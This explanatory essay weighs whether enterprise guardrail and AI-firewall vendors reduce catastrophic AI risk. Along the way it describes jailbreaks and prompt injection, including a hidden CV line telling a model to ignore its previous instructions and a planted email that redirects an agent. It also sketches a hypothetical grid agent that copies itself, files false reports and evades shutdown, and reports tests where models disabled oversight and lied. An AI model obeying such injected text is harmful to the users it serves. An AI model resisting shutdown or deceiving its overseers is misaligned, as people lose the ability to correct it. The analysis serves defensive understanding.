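# Do enterprise LLM security products reduce catastrophic AI risk?

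## What guardrails and AI firewalls do, and what is meant by catastrophic risk

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A few companies train the most capable models, and many other businesses build products on them, such as shopping assistants or tools that search a firm's own files. A third group sells those businesses software for policing the models. Much of this software consists of guardrails, which sit outside the model, check what goes in or comes out, and block, alter or flag it. A guardrail sold as a network layer between the users, the application and the model is usually called an AI firewall. Other products deliberately attack an application to find its weak points.

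Some sellers call this AI safety. Red Hat, for example, titled its manual for one guardrail *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*. Many researchers use the same phrase for the effort to prevent disasters caused by AI, and it isn't obvious how closely the two activities are related.

An application of this kind usually involves two companies. The model provider trains the model and serves or releases it. The deployer builds a product or an internal tool on that model, and is the security vendors' usual customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate models in use, makes much the same distinction, and separates both companies from the end user and from anyone who retrains the model later. The provider can change the model and check every request that reaches its servers, while a deployer that rents a model can change only what surrounds it. Open-weight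 models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the exception, because a deployer can retrain one and the provider cannot see the traffic.

### One request, step by step

An imaginary online kitchenware shop rents a model for its customer-service assistant. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's developers have already written a system prompt, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as application-specific instructions typically placed before other input. In it, they instruct the assistant to stay polite, talk only about the shop's goods and refund nothing above $50.

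The message first meets an input filter. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes one that runs on the network company's own servers, between the customer and the application. Separate detectors check each message for prompt injection (text meant to make the model drop its instructions), personal data and toxic topics. The system attaches the results to the request as labels, then logs or blocks the request according to rules the shop has written. The filter can also use facts about the sender. In Cloudflare's example, a suspicious prompt comes from an address that has been probing the login page. The filter can't use the model's answer, which doesn't exist yet. It also has little time. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps) describes an earlier version of the product that gave each check two seconds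 to finish, then went ahead with whatever results it had.

After the kettle message passes, the application fetches the shop's returns policy from a database and gives both to the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the toolkit that Red Hat packages, describes a check on retrieved documents and another on the course of the conversation, though checks on input and output are the most common.

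Next, the model runs. If the customer had asked for something the provider trained the model to refuse, it might have refused even without a guardrail. Some guardrails inspect the model's internal calculations as it runs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, that those calculations are inaccessible when the model is closed and used through a provider's interface, as the shop's is.

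The model's output at this point is a tool call, a structured line of text that tells the shop's software to refund $38 on order 4471. A model that can use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal is an agent. A check on tool calls can compare the tool's name, the amount and the order number with a list of what the assistant may do. This differs from judging text. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting agents' actions, gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer. A general content classifier will judge the command by the words around it and has no separate test for whether the action is irreversible. Tool checks may take extra work to install. In the standard path that Red Hat documents, a message goes through the input checks, the model and the output checks. A deployer that wants a tool call checked can send it to a separate address.

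Next, the output filter examines the reply before the customer gets it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that uses two lists, one of what the agent's replies should look like and one of what they must not contain, such as confidential data or a promise of something the agent can't do. An output filter can stop a bad reply even when an attack has already influenced the agent, but it can't reverse a refund the agent has already issued. If the filter blocks a reply, the customer gets a stock refusal. Finer tools can mask a phone number, substitute a prepared answer or cut the reply off partway through. When Radwan and Deschamps wrote, Cloudflare's product checked only inputs, and checks on replies were still planned.

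The last step is logging. Radwan and Deschamps explain that their system records the verdict on a prompt but never stores the prompt itself, which protects the customer's privacy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, instead suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which may mean the full input and output as well as every tool call, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. With only a log of verdicts, the shop can count attacks but can't work out afterwards what an attacker wanted.

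### What the vendors sell, and to whom

Content filters are the oldest of these products. Cloudflare built its filter on Llama Guard 3, an openly available model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and names a category, such as hate, sexual content, self-harm or criminal planning. Buyers can add their own topics. Cloudflare suggests that a retailer might track when customers ask about a competitor's products, and a bank might watch for mentions of particular securities. Data-leak filters find and mask names, card numbers and passwords. Other detectors look for attacks on the model.

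Wang and colleagues group guardrails by whether they evaluate text with fixed rules, a small statistical classifier, or a second language model. Researchers call any such external filter or detector a supervision system. Guardrails also differ in how much of a conversation they examine at once. A filter that examines each message alone will miss an attack that a user spreads over ten innocent-looking messages, while one that examines the whole conversation can in principle catch it.

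Agent permission and monitoring tools control what a model may do as well as what it may write. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) describe a layer that would combine all these functions, intercept each tool call, apply a separate policy to each tool and screen what the tool sends back. They work for NeuralTrust, which sells such a firewall, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that existing defenses are too fragmented and a unified firewall is needed. Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't depend on their product, though. For example, an attacker may get the model to ignore a $50 refund limit in its system prompt, but the same limit in the shop's payment software holds whatever the model writes.

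Automated attack testing software sends an application large numbers of hostile prompts and reports which ones worked. It doesn't block attacks, so the deployer has to fix the flaws it finds. The testing is an automated form of what NIST calls red teaming, a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods.

The buyers are mostly corporate security teams. At Newfold Digital, the company behind the web hosts Bluehost and HostGator, each team was building its own safeguards, and a systems architect quoted by Cloudflare expected gaps to appear. Such buyers fear ordinary business losses. An attacker might talk the assistant into giving refunds and discounts, extract other customers' records, or run up the bill for the model. Radwan and Deschamps add concerns about legal obligations and brand integrity, and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated the racist messages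 people fed it. Cloudflare's sales page *AI Security for Apps* offers to protect the buyer's reputation by keeping AI from going "off script".

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues list what their firewall protects, and nearly all of it belongs to the buyer or its customers: tools, databases, personal data, credentials, and logs. But they explain the product with the example of a user who asks an assistant to play a compliance auditor and then requests steps for building a bomb. Blocking that request spares the company bad publicity, and it might also protect people who have no connection with the company. Any argument that these products prevent catastrophes has to start from cases like this, where protecting the buyer may also protect outsiders.

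### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and two error rates

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model do what its provider trained it to refuse. Suppose the provider has trained the model never to swear. A customer asks the kitchenware assistant to swear, and it declines. The customer then asks it to play a rude ship's parrot, and it swears in that role. The customer hasn't broken into any system, but has found a framing that the training didn't cover.

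Prompt injection is text that makes a model abandon its developer's or user's instructions, and it is often hidden in something the model processes for the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a document and doesn't need access to the system. Here the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying prompt injection when they meant jailbreaking. The distinction matters for catastrophic risk because jailbreaks mainly affect what dangerous people can get from a model, while injections mainly affect who controls an agent.

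David C explains that prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text, and predicts the next piece from all of it. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the form's contents, so that the database can never treat the contents as a command. Because language models have no such separation, David C concludes that the flaw may never have a complete fix and tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it.

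Vendors and researchers measure a filter's quality by its detection rate, the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every harmless item. Wang and colleagues report a "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that get through, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

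Suppose the shop's assistant gets 100,000 messages a month, of which 100 are attacks. A filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the attacks and flags 999 harmless messages, or about eleven false alarms for each attack caught. Many filters produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which blocking starts. A stricter setting catches more attacks but annoys more customers. The shop makes this choice with its own losses in mind, so if it loses a sale each time it wrongly blocks a customer, it has good reason to choose a looser setting.

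Both rates also depend on what the tester counted as harmful. A high detection rate on insults is very weak evidence that a product will detect questions about nerve agents.

### Two routes to catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Information that a person could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count. The act's duties fall on those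 who train the largest models, and it uses "deploy" to mean the provider's release of a model, so the kitchenware shop has no duties under it.

Fifty deaths is a legal threshold, but the cases that worry researchers most are far larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, groups them under malicious use and malfunctions.

Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm. For example, someone with a little training in microbiology who wants to start an epidemic might spend several weeks asking a chat model about practical problems, any of which might have ended the attempt, and get answers good enough to keep going. The model only answers questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help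 novices in this way. It is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials would hold such a person back.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Suppose an electricity company puts an agent in charge of balancing its grid and gives it wide access to cloud servers. The agent was trained to maximize a performance score, a rough stand-in for what the company wanted. When engineers decide to switch it off, which would stop it from earning the score, the agent copies itself to other servers, files false status reports and keeps issuing commands to the grid. Nobody can find every copy, so people can no longer correct or stop the system, a situation called loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term to also include cases in which people passively cede control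 and have no clear way to get it back.

The second scenario is more speculative than the first, but parts of it have already appeared in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Such tests provide evidence of separate abilities, which the Singapore paper distinguishes from evidence that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

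Unlike the grid agent, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction in an email got its harmful aim from an outsider. The hijacking is therefore a form of misuse, even though the damage can look the same to control room operators.

How much harm a misaligned system could do depends heavily on where it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things to check: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds lacks the opportunities for harm that a system with access to cloud computing has.

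A guardrail at that shop could lower the chance of harm to millions of people only in one of three ways. It could catch a request from someone using the shop's assistant to seek help with a weapon. The same product, installed around a far more powerful agent, could stop that agent if its own aims had gone wrong. Or the vendor could learn or build something while serving such customers that model providers then use to improve their safeguards. Which of these, if any, happens in practice?

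## The case for counting these vendors as part of AI safety

Some people who want to prevent AI catastrophes think guardrail vendors can help. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make the fullest case in *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), an essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. They list products an AI safety company could sell, including run-time guardrails for businesses, content screening, attack testing and monitoring for misuse. Both have a stake in this. Mawby is building an AI safety company, and Landes is head of community and events at BlueDot, whose *Incubator Week* offers up to $200,000 in grants to people who want to found AI safety organizations.

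### The card-payment analogy

When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the card details to a payment processor, which forwards them to the card network. The bank that issued the card approves the payment, and other systems then move the money. Mawby and Landes think it would be a mistake to leave all fraud prevention to banks, even though in a sense all fraud happens there, because the bank has to release the funds. Their reason is that another company in the chain may be able to catch a particular fraud more easily.

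A message to an AI application also passes through several layers of software, such as guardrails, tools that choose which model answers, monitoring tools and finally the provider's own safeguards. Mawby and Landes conclude that working on safety only at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, would be like securing the financial system by regulating only banks. They accept that work at the labs is necessary, but doubt that it's the most efficient or robust approach on its own.

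For catastrophic misuse, the argument assumes that dangerous requests pass through the vendor's guardrail and that the guardrail catches some that the provider misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the provider's safeguards miss 10% of requests for help with a weapon and the guardrail misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of the requests get past both. If the same disguises fool both, the figure stays at 10%. If the mistakes are unrelated but only one dangerous request in twenty goes through an application with a guardrail, 9.6% of all dangerous requests succeed, compared with 10% without any guardrails.

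A guardrail may well catch some requests that the provider misses. The provider serves virologists as well as people who might want to start an epidemic, so it can't refuse every question about viruses. The kitchenware shop can, because its customers don't need to ask about them. A filter that allows only questions about the shop's goods could stop many weapons questions without having to detect that they're dangerous. Mawby and Landes don't use this example, but it fits their point that a check is sometimes easier away from the center.

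Dangerous requests may not pass through the guardrail at all, because someone who wants help with a weapon can pick an application without one, just as a fraudster can pick a shop with poor checks. A careful shop still gains when fraud moves elsewhere, because somebody else bears the loss, but the public gains nothing when a dangerous request moves to another application. Card fraud is also common enough for companies to measure whether a new check reduces their losses, while epidemics are too rare for deployers to do the same.

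The analogy fits agents better. Mawby and Landes note that an agent's action may pass through several services before it takes effect, and that each is a chance to check it. The deployer usually picks those services, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't so easily choose a path without checks.

### Money, revenue and mandates

Mawby and Landes also argue that companies can grow faster than charities. They estimate that venture capitalists invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025. One startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, which they compare with what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers spend in a year. A company can also offer its staff shares and look for another investor if one loses interest. *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026), a post that draws on their essay, cites the FTX Future Fund as an example of how fragile charitable funding can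 be. The fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022.

The venture capital figures cover AI companies in general, so they support the argument only if investors would also back safety products. Mawby and Landes call this a hypothesis that founders can test, and they concede that safety products can be hard to sell.

It's also hard to say how large the funding gap is. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post from the research organization Apart, compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. It listed Lakera, which sells a guardrail, as an example of safety in deployment. A commenter asked whether the $67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, monitoring and security. The reply was that this was completely right, and that the main point was the safety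 field's failure to use commercial markets. But if Lakera's work counts as AI safety, so does a good part of the $67 billion, and the gap is smaller than the post suggested, while if it doesn't count, more companies like Lakera won't close the gap.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston argues from the history of cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry. He says it helped the internet economy grow because companies can expand only when users, partners and regulators trust their systems. Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund, so he stands to profit if companies like these succeed. The fund offers each startup $100,000 in exchange for a right to future shares, according to a listing titled *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*.

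Ralston says his fund backs companies building "guardrails", but he uses the word much more broadly than the vendors do. One of his examples, Lucid Computing, verifies where in the world an AI model is running. Another develops insurance standards for agents, and a third defends small businesses against digital attacks. As he describes them, none of the three sells a filter for language model applications. His argument may be right about safety companies in general and still be weak evidence about these filters.

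Mawby and Landes value revenue as feedback as well as funding. A researcher on a grant can spend years on the wrong problem if grantmakers and colleagues find the work convincing, whereas a company with a useless product runs out of money and visibly fails. This argument assumes that buyers want what would make the world safer. But a guardrail that misses every question about nerve agents can sell as well as one that catches them if no buyer tests for this.

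The experience of Harriet Farlow, who founded the Australian AI security company Mileva Security Labs, also counts against the premise. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026), she recalls learning that most organizations cared about privacy, compliance, governance and damage to their reputation, and had little interest in highly capable AI or long-term risks.

Mawby and Landes could accept all of this, since they open their essay by calling markets "terrible at pricing safety". They are comparing markets with research, where people also have bad incentives, such as the need to publish at prestigious conferences and please funders. That's a fair reply to anyone who thinks charities are free of such pressures. Still, a grantmaker who worries about epidemics can ask an applicant about them, while the kitchenware shop has no reason to ask.

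A vendor could in principle do more than its customers ask. Mawby and Landes use Cloudflare as a model, because it began by delivering web pages faster and now makes security decisions that affect billions of people. Through Project Galileo, it gives free protection to the websites of journalists and activists. Similarly, a company that sits in front of thousands of AI applications could switch on a filter for weapons questions in all of them at once. The company would have to be willing to do this, and its customers would have to accept the false alarms.

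The essay's argument about regulation is more promising. Mawby and Landes write, "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." They also cite an estimate that Volvo saved a million lives by developing the three-point seat belt and giving away the patent. A legal requirement would partly solve the problem of attackers switching to unfiltered applications, because every application within the law's reach would have a filter, but it wouldn't stop someone from running an open-weight model at home.

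The product would also have to work against the harm the law is meant to prevent. Engineers could measure what seat belts did in crashes, but a regulator who requires "a guardrail" might get one that looks for insults and card numbers. The California act places no duties on shops like the kitchenware seller, so it doesn't require them to use a guardrail.

### "We cannot have safe AI without secure AI"

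That sentence is from Farlow, who was acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, while studying for a doctorate on how attackers can manipulate machine learning systems. When she began working on AI security in 2020, effective altruists, who have been prominent in AI safety, didn't regard it as part of AI safety. She has also met the objection that securing ordinary business systems is too short-term because it deals with present models and harms, while the real danger lies with future superintelligence.

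Her reply starts from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that an AI system isn't safe if outsiders can manipulate it. Even if the electricity company's agent has exactly the aims its developers intended, an attacker who can hide instructions in a maintenance report might get it to cut off a city's power.

Security work on AI doesn't necessarily reduce catastrophic risk. A kitchenware shop could secure its refund assistant perfectly without making a power grid's AI agent any harder to hijack. To count the shop's security vendor as part of AI safety, one also has to think that the vendor's methods, staff or products will reach systems where a failure could kill many people.

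The careers organization 80,000 Hours doesn't give this kind of work priority, even though its *AI security* (2026) traces most of the worst outcomes from AI to security failures. Its examples are a state stealing a model, terrorists using a jailbroken model to design a virus, an AI subverting the systems meant to monitor it, and a secret training run that sets off an arms race. A deployer's guardrail wouldn't prevent the theft or the secret training run. It might help against the terrorists if they used that deployer's application, and against the subversive AI if someone had installed the guardrail where that AI was running.

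According to 80,000 Hours, many AI security jobs look like conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. It considers this work useful but much less neglected, and outside its focus. It describes a crowded market in which very few firms work on controlling misaligned AI or defending systems against state-backed attackers. This advice is about where one more person would do the most good, so existing vendors may still be doing some good.

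Farlow's second, less direct argument is that compliance rules create budgets for training, which produces experts who can later work on larger risks. Her company markets a course as useful for compliance, governance, risk management and employability. Students build a machine learning model, see what happens when someone manipulates it, and learn about evaluations and AI safety. She reports that by the end they say they're alarmed and want to do something.

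If this is right, the vendors could matter because they train people, even if their products never stop a catastrophe. Farlow puts the number of cybersecurity professionals at about five million, so even a small fraction of them would be a big addition to a small field. But her evidence comes from people who paid for her course, and she says her view may be biased. She also says that interested professionals who look for a way to contribute tend to find openings mostly in enterprise security, governance or compliance. She doesn't say how many have gone on to work on catastrophic risk.

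LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, rejected Farlow's essay through an automated screen, so it hasn't been publicly criticized there the way the BlueDot essay was.

### Three conditions, applied to a guardrail vendor

*Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024) opens with Lakera's progress in securing access to language models, and lists the company among a growing number of technical startups trying to secure AI. It adds that these companies vary in how much they help contain a superintelligence. Kran co-founded Apart, which ran the startup hackathon that the post reports on, and Seldon Labs, which invests in new companies in this area. He therefore has an institutional and a financial interest in a positive answer to the title's question.

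They expect a company to have a positive impact if its profit incentive is completely aligned with improving AI safety, it has the technical depth to shape how companies deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and it doesn't compete with the labs trying to build it. They don't apply these conditions to Lakera.

A typical guardrail vendor easily meets the condition about competition, because it builds small text classifiers or uses existing ones and has no plans to train a frontier model.

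The vendors' technical depth varies. Cloudflare, whose content filter uses a model built elsewhere, is mostly expert in handling heavy traffic quickly. NeuralTrust's staff have published a design that covers agents and their tools, which is closer to what Kran and Vaidheeswaran seem to have in mind. But a company can know a great deal about attacks on shopping assistants and still have little influence over how a lab deploys its most powerful system.

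Most vendors would fail the condition about profit. A vendor earns money by reducing its customers' losses, which sometimes also reduces larger risks. The hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak customer records resembles one that could hijack a far more powerful agent, so customers are paying for better defenses against a problem that also matters for such agents. But blocking weapons questions can conflict with profit, because a vendor that made its filter stricter to catch one such question in ten million messages might lose customers to a rival.

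The incentive is partly aligned, but the condition requires it to be "completely" aligned. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly every company, including some that Kran and Vaidheeswaran admire. A looser standard would include some guardrail vendors, but someone would have to decide how much alignment is enough, and the post gives no criterion for that.

Their own evidence is thin. The weekend hackathon drew 101 signups and produced 11 final entries, after which they said they were cautiously optimistic. That shows only that people can think of safety businesses. One project they highlight was a website where AI companies would post safety problems and pay for solutions. Its designers planned to start with non-catastrophic risks, because these would attract more participants, and move on to harder problems later.

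### Do safety companies stay safety companies?

A common plan is to start with ordinary problems and move to catastrophic ones later. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho expects many startups to begin with short-term safety concerns, which would prepare them to tackle long-term risks. Ho was about to found a company when he wrote this, and went on to run the AI startup Goodfire. One of his ideas was software for monitoring language models. He thought it might give early warning of dangerous abilities, but that most of what customers watched for would be mundane.

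Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, replied to Ho by describing how such a plan could go wrong. An organization sets out to test the most capable models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few companies make them, while many more use less capable models and would pay well for tests of their own applications. It shifts toward those customers in steps that each seem sensible at the time. Eventually, some of its investors care only about the product and some of its staff only want to ship it. Hobbhahn still thought profitable safety work was possible, but hard. Ho agreed that the business model was critical, and added that culture and the choice of investors mattered too.

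The customers in Hobbhahn's story use less capable models for specific applications, much like the customers of guardrail vendors. A company that sold to such customers from the start hasn't drifted toward them, but it would have to resist the same pull to reach the systems that worry safety researchers.

Some readers put the objection to Mawby and Landes more bluntly, with one saying that AI safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. Their side replied that there weren't enough known examples to call this a pattern. The strongest example they considered was Anthropic, which began with safety as its purpose and now speeds up frontier AI, but has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The reply left open whether Anthropic has done more good than harm.

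*Why AI safety should be for profit* discusses OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2024 OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. This is alarming because OpenAI trains frontier models. A guardrail vendor that drifts from its safety mission will probably just sell more ordinary security. It would become irrelevant to catastrophic risk, which is much less harmful than increasing that risk.

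Mawby and Landes concede in the essay that many startups with a strong safety purpose will drift into neighboring markets or into making AI more capable. They argue that "mission drift is often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a bad one. That is surely true sometimes, but customers will abandon a product that doesn't work and also one that works well and mainly protects strangers. The founder sees the same falling sales in both cases. Mawby and Landes also count venture capital as an advantage, while Farlow seems to have drawn the opposite lesson. She told Pandagle (2026), in *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, that Mileva has no venture capital because she didn't want pressure to put short-term profit ahead of long-term security. She later had to sell her house to keep the company going until a government client paid.

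### What supporters concede

*There should be more alignment driven startups*, another post in favor of safety companies, predicts a significant rise in safetywashing, or presenting work as AI safety when it does little to reduce the risks that term suggests. Supporters of safety companies therefore can't base their case on what a company calls itself.

Some people also worry that effective products could add to the risk. Ralston thinks trust in AI will speed its adoption, and he counts this as a benefit. One reader of the BlueDot essay saw it as a danger, arguing that AI's failures slow its development and that fixing them would let it go faster. The reply was that money and national security drive the race, so better safety tools would hardly change its speed. Ralston gives the tools a larger role, since he expects the acceleration to stall unless somebody reduces the risks.

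Ralston, who invests in safety startups, states the clearest limit to the case. He writes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. He thinks these dangers require public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. The concession deserves some weight because an investor has an incentive to claim more. With that limit, his argument mainly covers harms that some customer will pay to prevent.

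## The case that they sell ordinary security, and two conclusions drawn from that

People who disagree about the vendors can still agree that they sell ordinary security. Like antivirus software and spam filters, AI firewalls and attack testing are meant to protect a company's data, money and reputation. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff imagines a sale. The head of security at a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and calls a vendor. The vendor runs its attack software on the company's models and shows that they will give customers bad advice or write hate speech. Alarmed, the head of security buys the vendor's guardrail on a large contract.

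Schulhoff calls this story somewhat speculative, but the losses in it are like those that Cloudflare and NeuralTrust describe when they explain their own products. The story includes no epidemic or power grid failure. Some people conclude that software sold to prevent such losses has little to do with catastrophes. Others think ordinary security is where society can stop a catastrophe, because an attacker with a very capable AI assistant still has to break into a computer or get hold of dangerous materials.

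### What a filter on a chatbot changes

Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models, and later studied defenses with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His essay gives advice to companies and is not about catastrophes, but most steps in its argument apply to catastrophes too.

He begins with automated attack testing. Nearly all current language models share one basic design, the transformer, and he says attackers can get past the defenses of all of them. A tool that searches for successful attacks will therefore always find some. The buyer learns that its chatbot has the same weakness as other chatbots, which it could have known without paying.

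He also thinks guardrails fail. The number of possible prompts, he writes, is a one followed by a million zeros, so a filter that stops 99% of attacks still misses more than anyone could test. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the percentage of attacks a filter stops can be estimated from a small random sample, however many possible prompts there are. He is more persuasive when he points out that attackers don't pick prompts at random. They keep changing an attack until it works, so a detection rate measured on a fixed list of old attacks is a poor guide to how well a filter will stop them.

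His argument about chatbots would hold even if he were wrong about this and the filters worked perfectly. Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant can only answer questions, not issue refunds, and a customer asks it how to make a nerve agent. If the shop uses an open-weight model, the customer can download the same model and ask it at home. If the shop rents a closed model, the customer can use the provider's own chat service or pay for direct access. The shop's filter changes where the customer asks, but not the model or the information it contains. Schulhoff concludes that only the labs can prevent dangerous output from the models they build, and that there is no point in putting guardrails on chatbots.

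"No point" is a slight overstatement. A provider can connect a series of worrying requests to one account, but when the requests come through the shop's assistant, the provider may see only the shop's account. A dangerous person might prefer that route for this reason, and a filter there would make it less attractive. The benefit is still small if there are plenty of other routes.

The argument also assumes that the application adds nothing to the model. A drug company's assistant might search unpublished laboratory notes, which nobody could get from the model alone. For such systems, Schulhoff recommends controlling which data the assistant can fetch for each user. For agents that write and run code, he recommends a sandbox, a closed environment from which the code can't reach outside data. He says a company deploying any of these systems doesn't need to worry about adversarial robustness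 in 99% of cases, but gives no source for the figure.

In his view, the real exposure begins when an agent both reads text from strangers and has permission to do something an attacker wants. In his example, a user asks an email assistant to read the day's messages and forward the operational ones to the chief of staff. One message contains hidden instructions to forward everything to an attacker. The assistant does so, and may also send the right messages to the chief of staff, so nothing looks wrong.

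He also reports that agents have been easier to attack than chatbots in his studies. He suspects this is because a developer can tell a model never to discuss bombs, but can't tell an email agent never to send email. If he is right, filters work best on chatbots, where he thinks they make no difference, and worst on agents, where a good filter would be valuable.

Schulhoff considers some of what the vendors sell very useful, including tools for observability (recording what an AI system does), compliance and governance. He also sees some use for narrow guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. He recommends testing the places where a model connects to other software, because most of the prompt injection problems he sees come from ordinary mistakes, such as giving a program access to data it doesn't need. Some vendors sell permission controls for agents, which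 come close to what he recommends, so his criticism applies mainly to prompt filters and tools that attack only the model.

In February 2026 he corrected a passage about agents. It concerned CaMeL, a defense that, as he describes it, works out which permissions a task needs before the agent reads anything untrustworthy. An agent that only has to summarize emails gets no permission to send any, so a hidden instruction can't make it leak them. He originally wrote that this fails when a task requires both reading and sending. He then wrote in a note that he had mischaracterized the original version of CaMeL, and that the attack he described doesn't work against it. The correction makes permission controls look better than he first suggested, but his argument about chatbots doesn't depend on this passage.

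Schulhoff also has a financial interest, since his company sells courses, a certificate, private attack testing and security advice. The essay recommends that companies hire an expert or retrain their staff, and he gains if they spend less on software and more on people. But he also tells most readers that attacking a model by itself is a waste of time, which probably hurts part of his business.

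He expects people to get hurt as companies deploy more capable agents and robots. Applied to catastrophes, his argument is that the danger may be real but these filters won't do much to reduce it.

### Buyers pay to avoid their own losses

Even a perfect filter would catch only what its buyer wanted it to catch. Suppose a stricter filter would cost the kitchenware shop $5,000 a year in lost sales, but would lower by one in 100,000 the yearly chance that the shop's assistant contributes to a $1 billion disaster. That reduction is worth $10,000 a year to society, so the shop ought to install the filter. But if the shop is worth $2 million, it can't lose more than that, even if a court holds it responsible for everything, so the filter saves it at most an expected $20 a year. The numbers are invented, but the gap between $10,000 and $20 is why one would expect companies to buy too little protection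 for outsiders.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Moore and Anderson (2011), in a survey of research on the economics of security, give the example of medical records systems, which hospital directors and insurers buy to manage accounts and control costs. Those aims can conflict with patients' interest in privacy. In *Information Security Economics*, they cite earlier work that compares insecure computers to air pollution. They also report that British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, possibly because staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that the people at risk are safe.

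Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it causes. An article in Lawfare argues that this is one reason frontier AI companies invest too little in safety, and proposes making them jointly liable for whatever a single company can't pay. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Baker agrees with Ball about the structure of the problem but thinks he understates the company's remaining incentive to invest in safety. A small deployer would go bankrupt from far less damage than Anthropic would.

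Buyers of security products sometimes protect other people by accident. *Information Security Economics* describes a study of LoJack, a system that helps owners recover stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, trading in stolen cars became too risky and car theft plummeted, which also benefited people who hadn't paid for the system. A guardrail that only refuses a request doesn't have this effect, because the person asking can try somewhere else at no risk. A guardrail that recorded and reported attempts to get help with weapons might protect people beyond its buyers.

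A company can also be made to take outsiders into account. A paper from the Mercatus Center (2012) argues that private parties often manage this in cybersecurity without government intervention. For instance, a model provider could require every deployer, by contract, to install a weapons filter. The kitchenware shop would then buy one to comply with its contract. Without that requirement, it has almost no reason to pay for one.

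In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, tells founders to try a nonprofit first, because customers usually want something that improves their own lives immediately. *The case for AGI safety products* is more hopeful about companies, but only where the problem that customers pay to solve is close to the one that matters for very capable AI. Defenses against hijacked agents meet that test better than filters for weapons questions do, and they also better meet Kran and Vaidheeswaran's condition about profit.

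### Defending the places where harm happens

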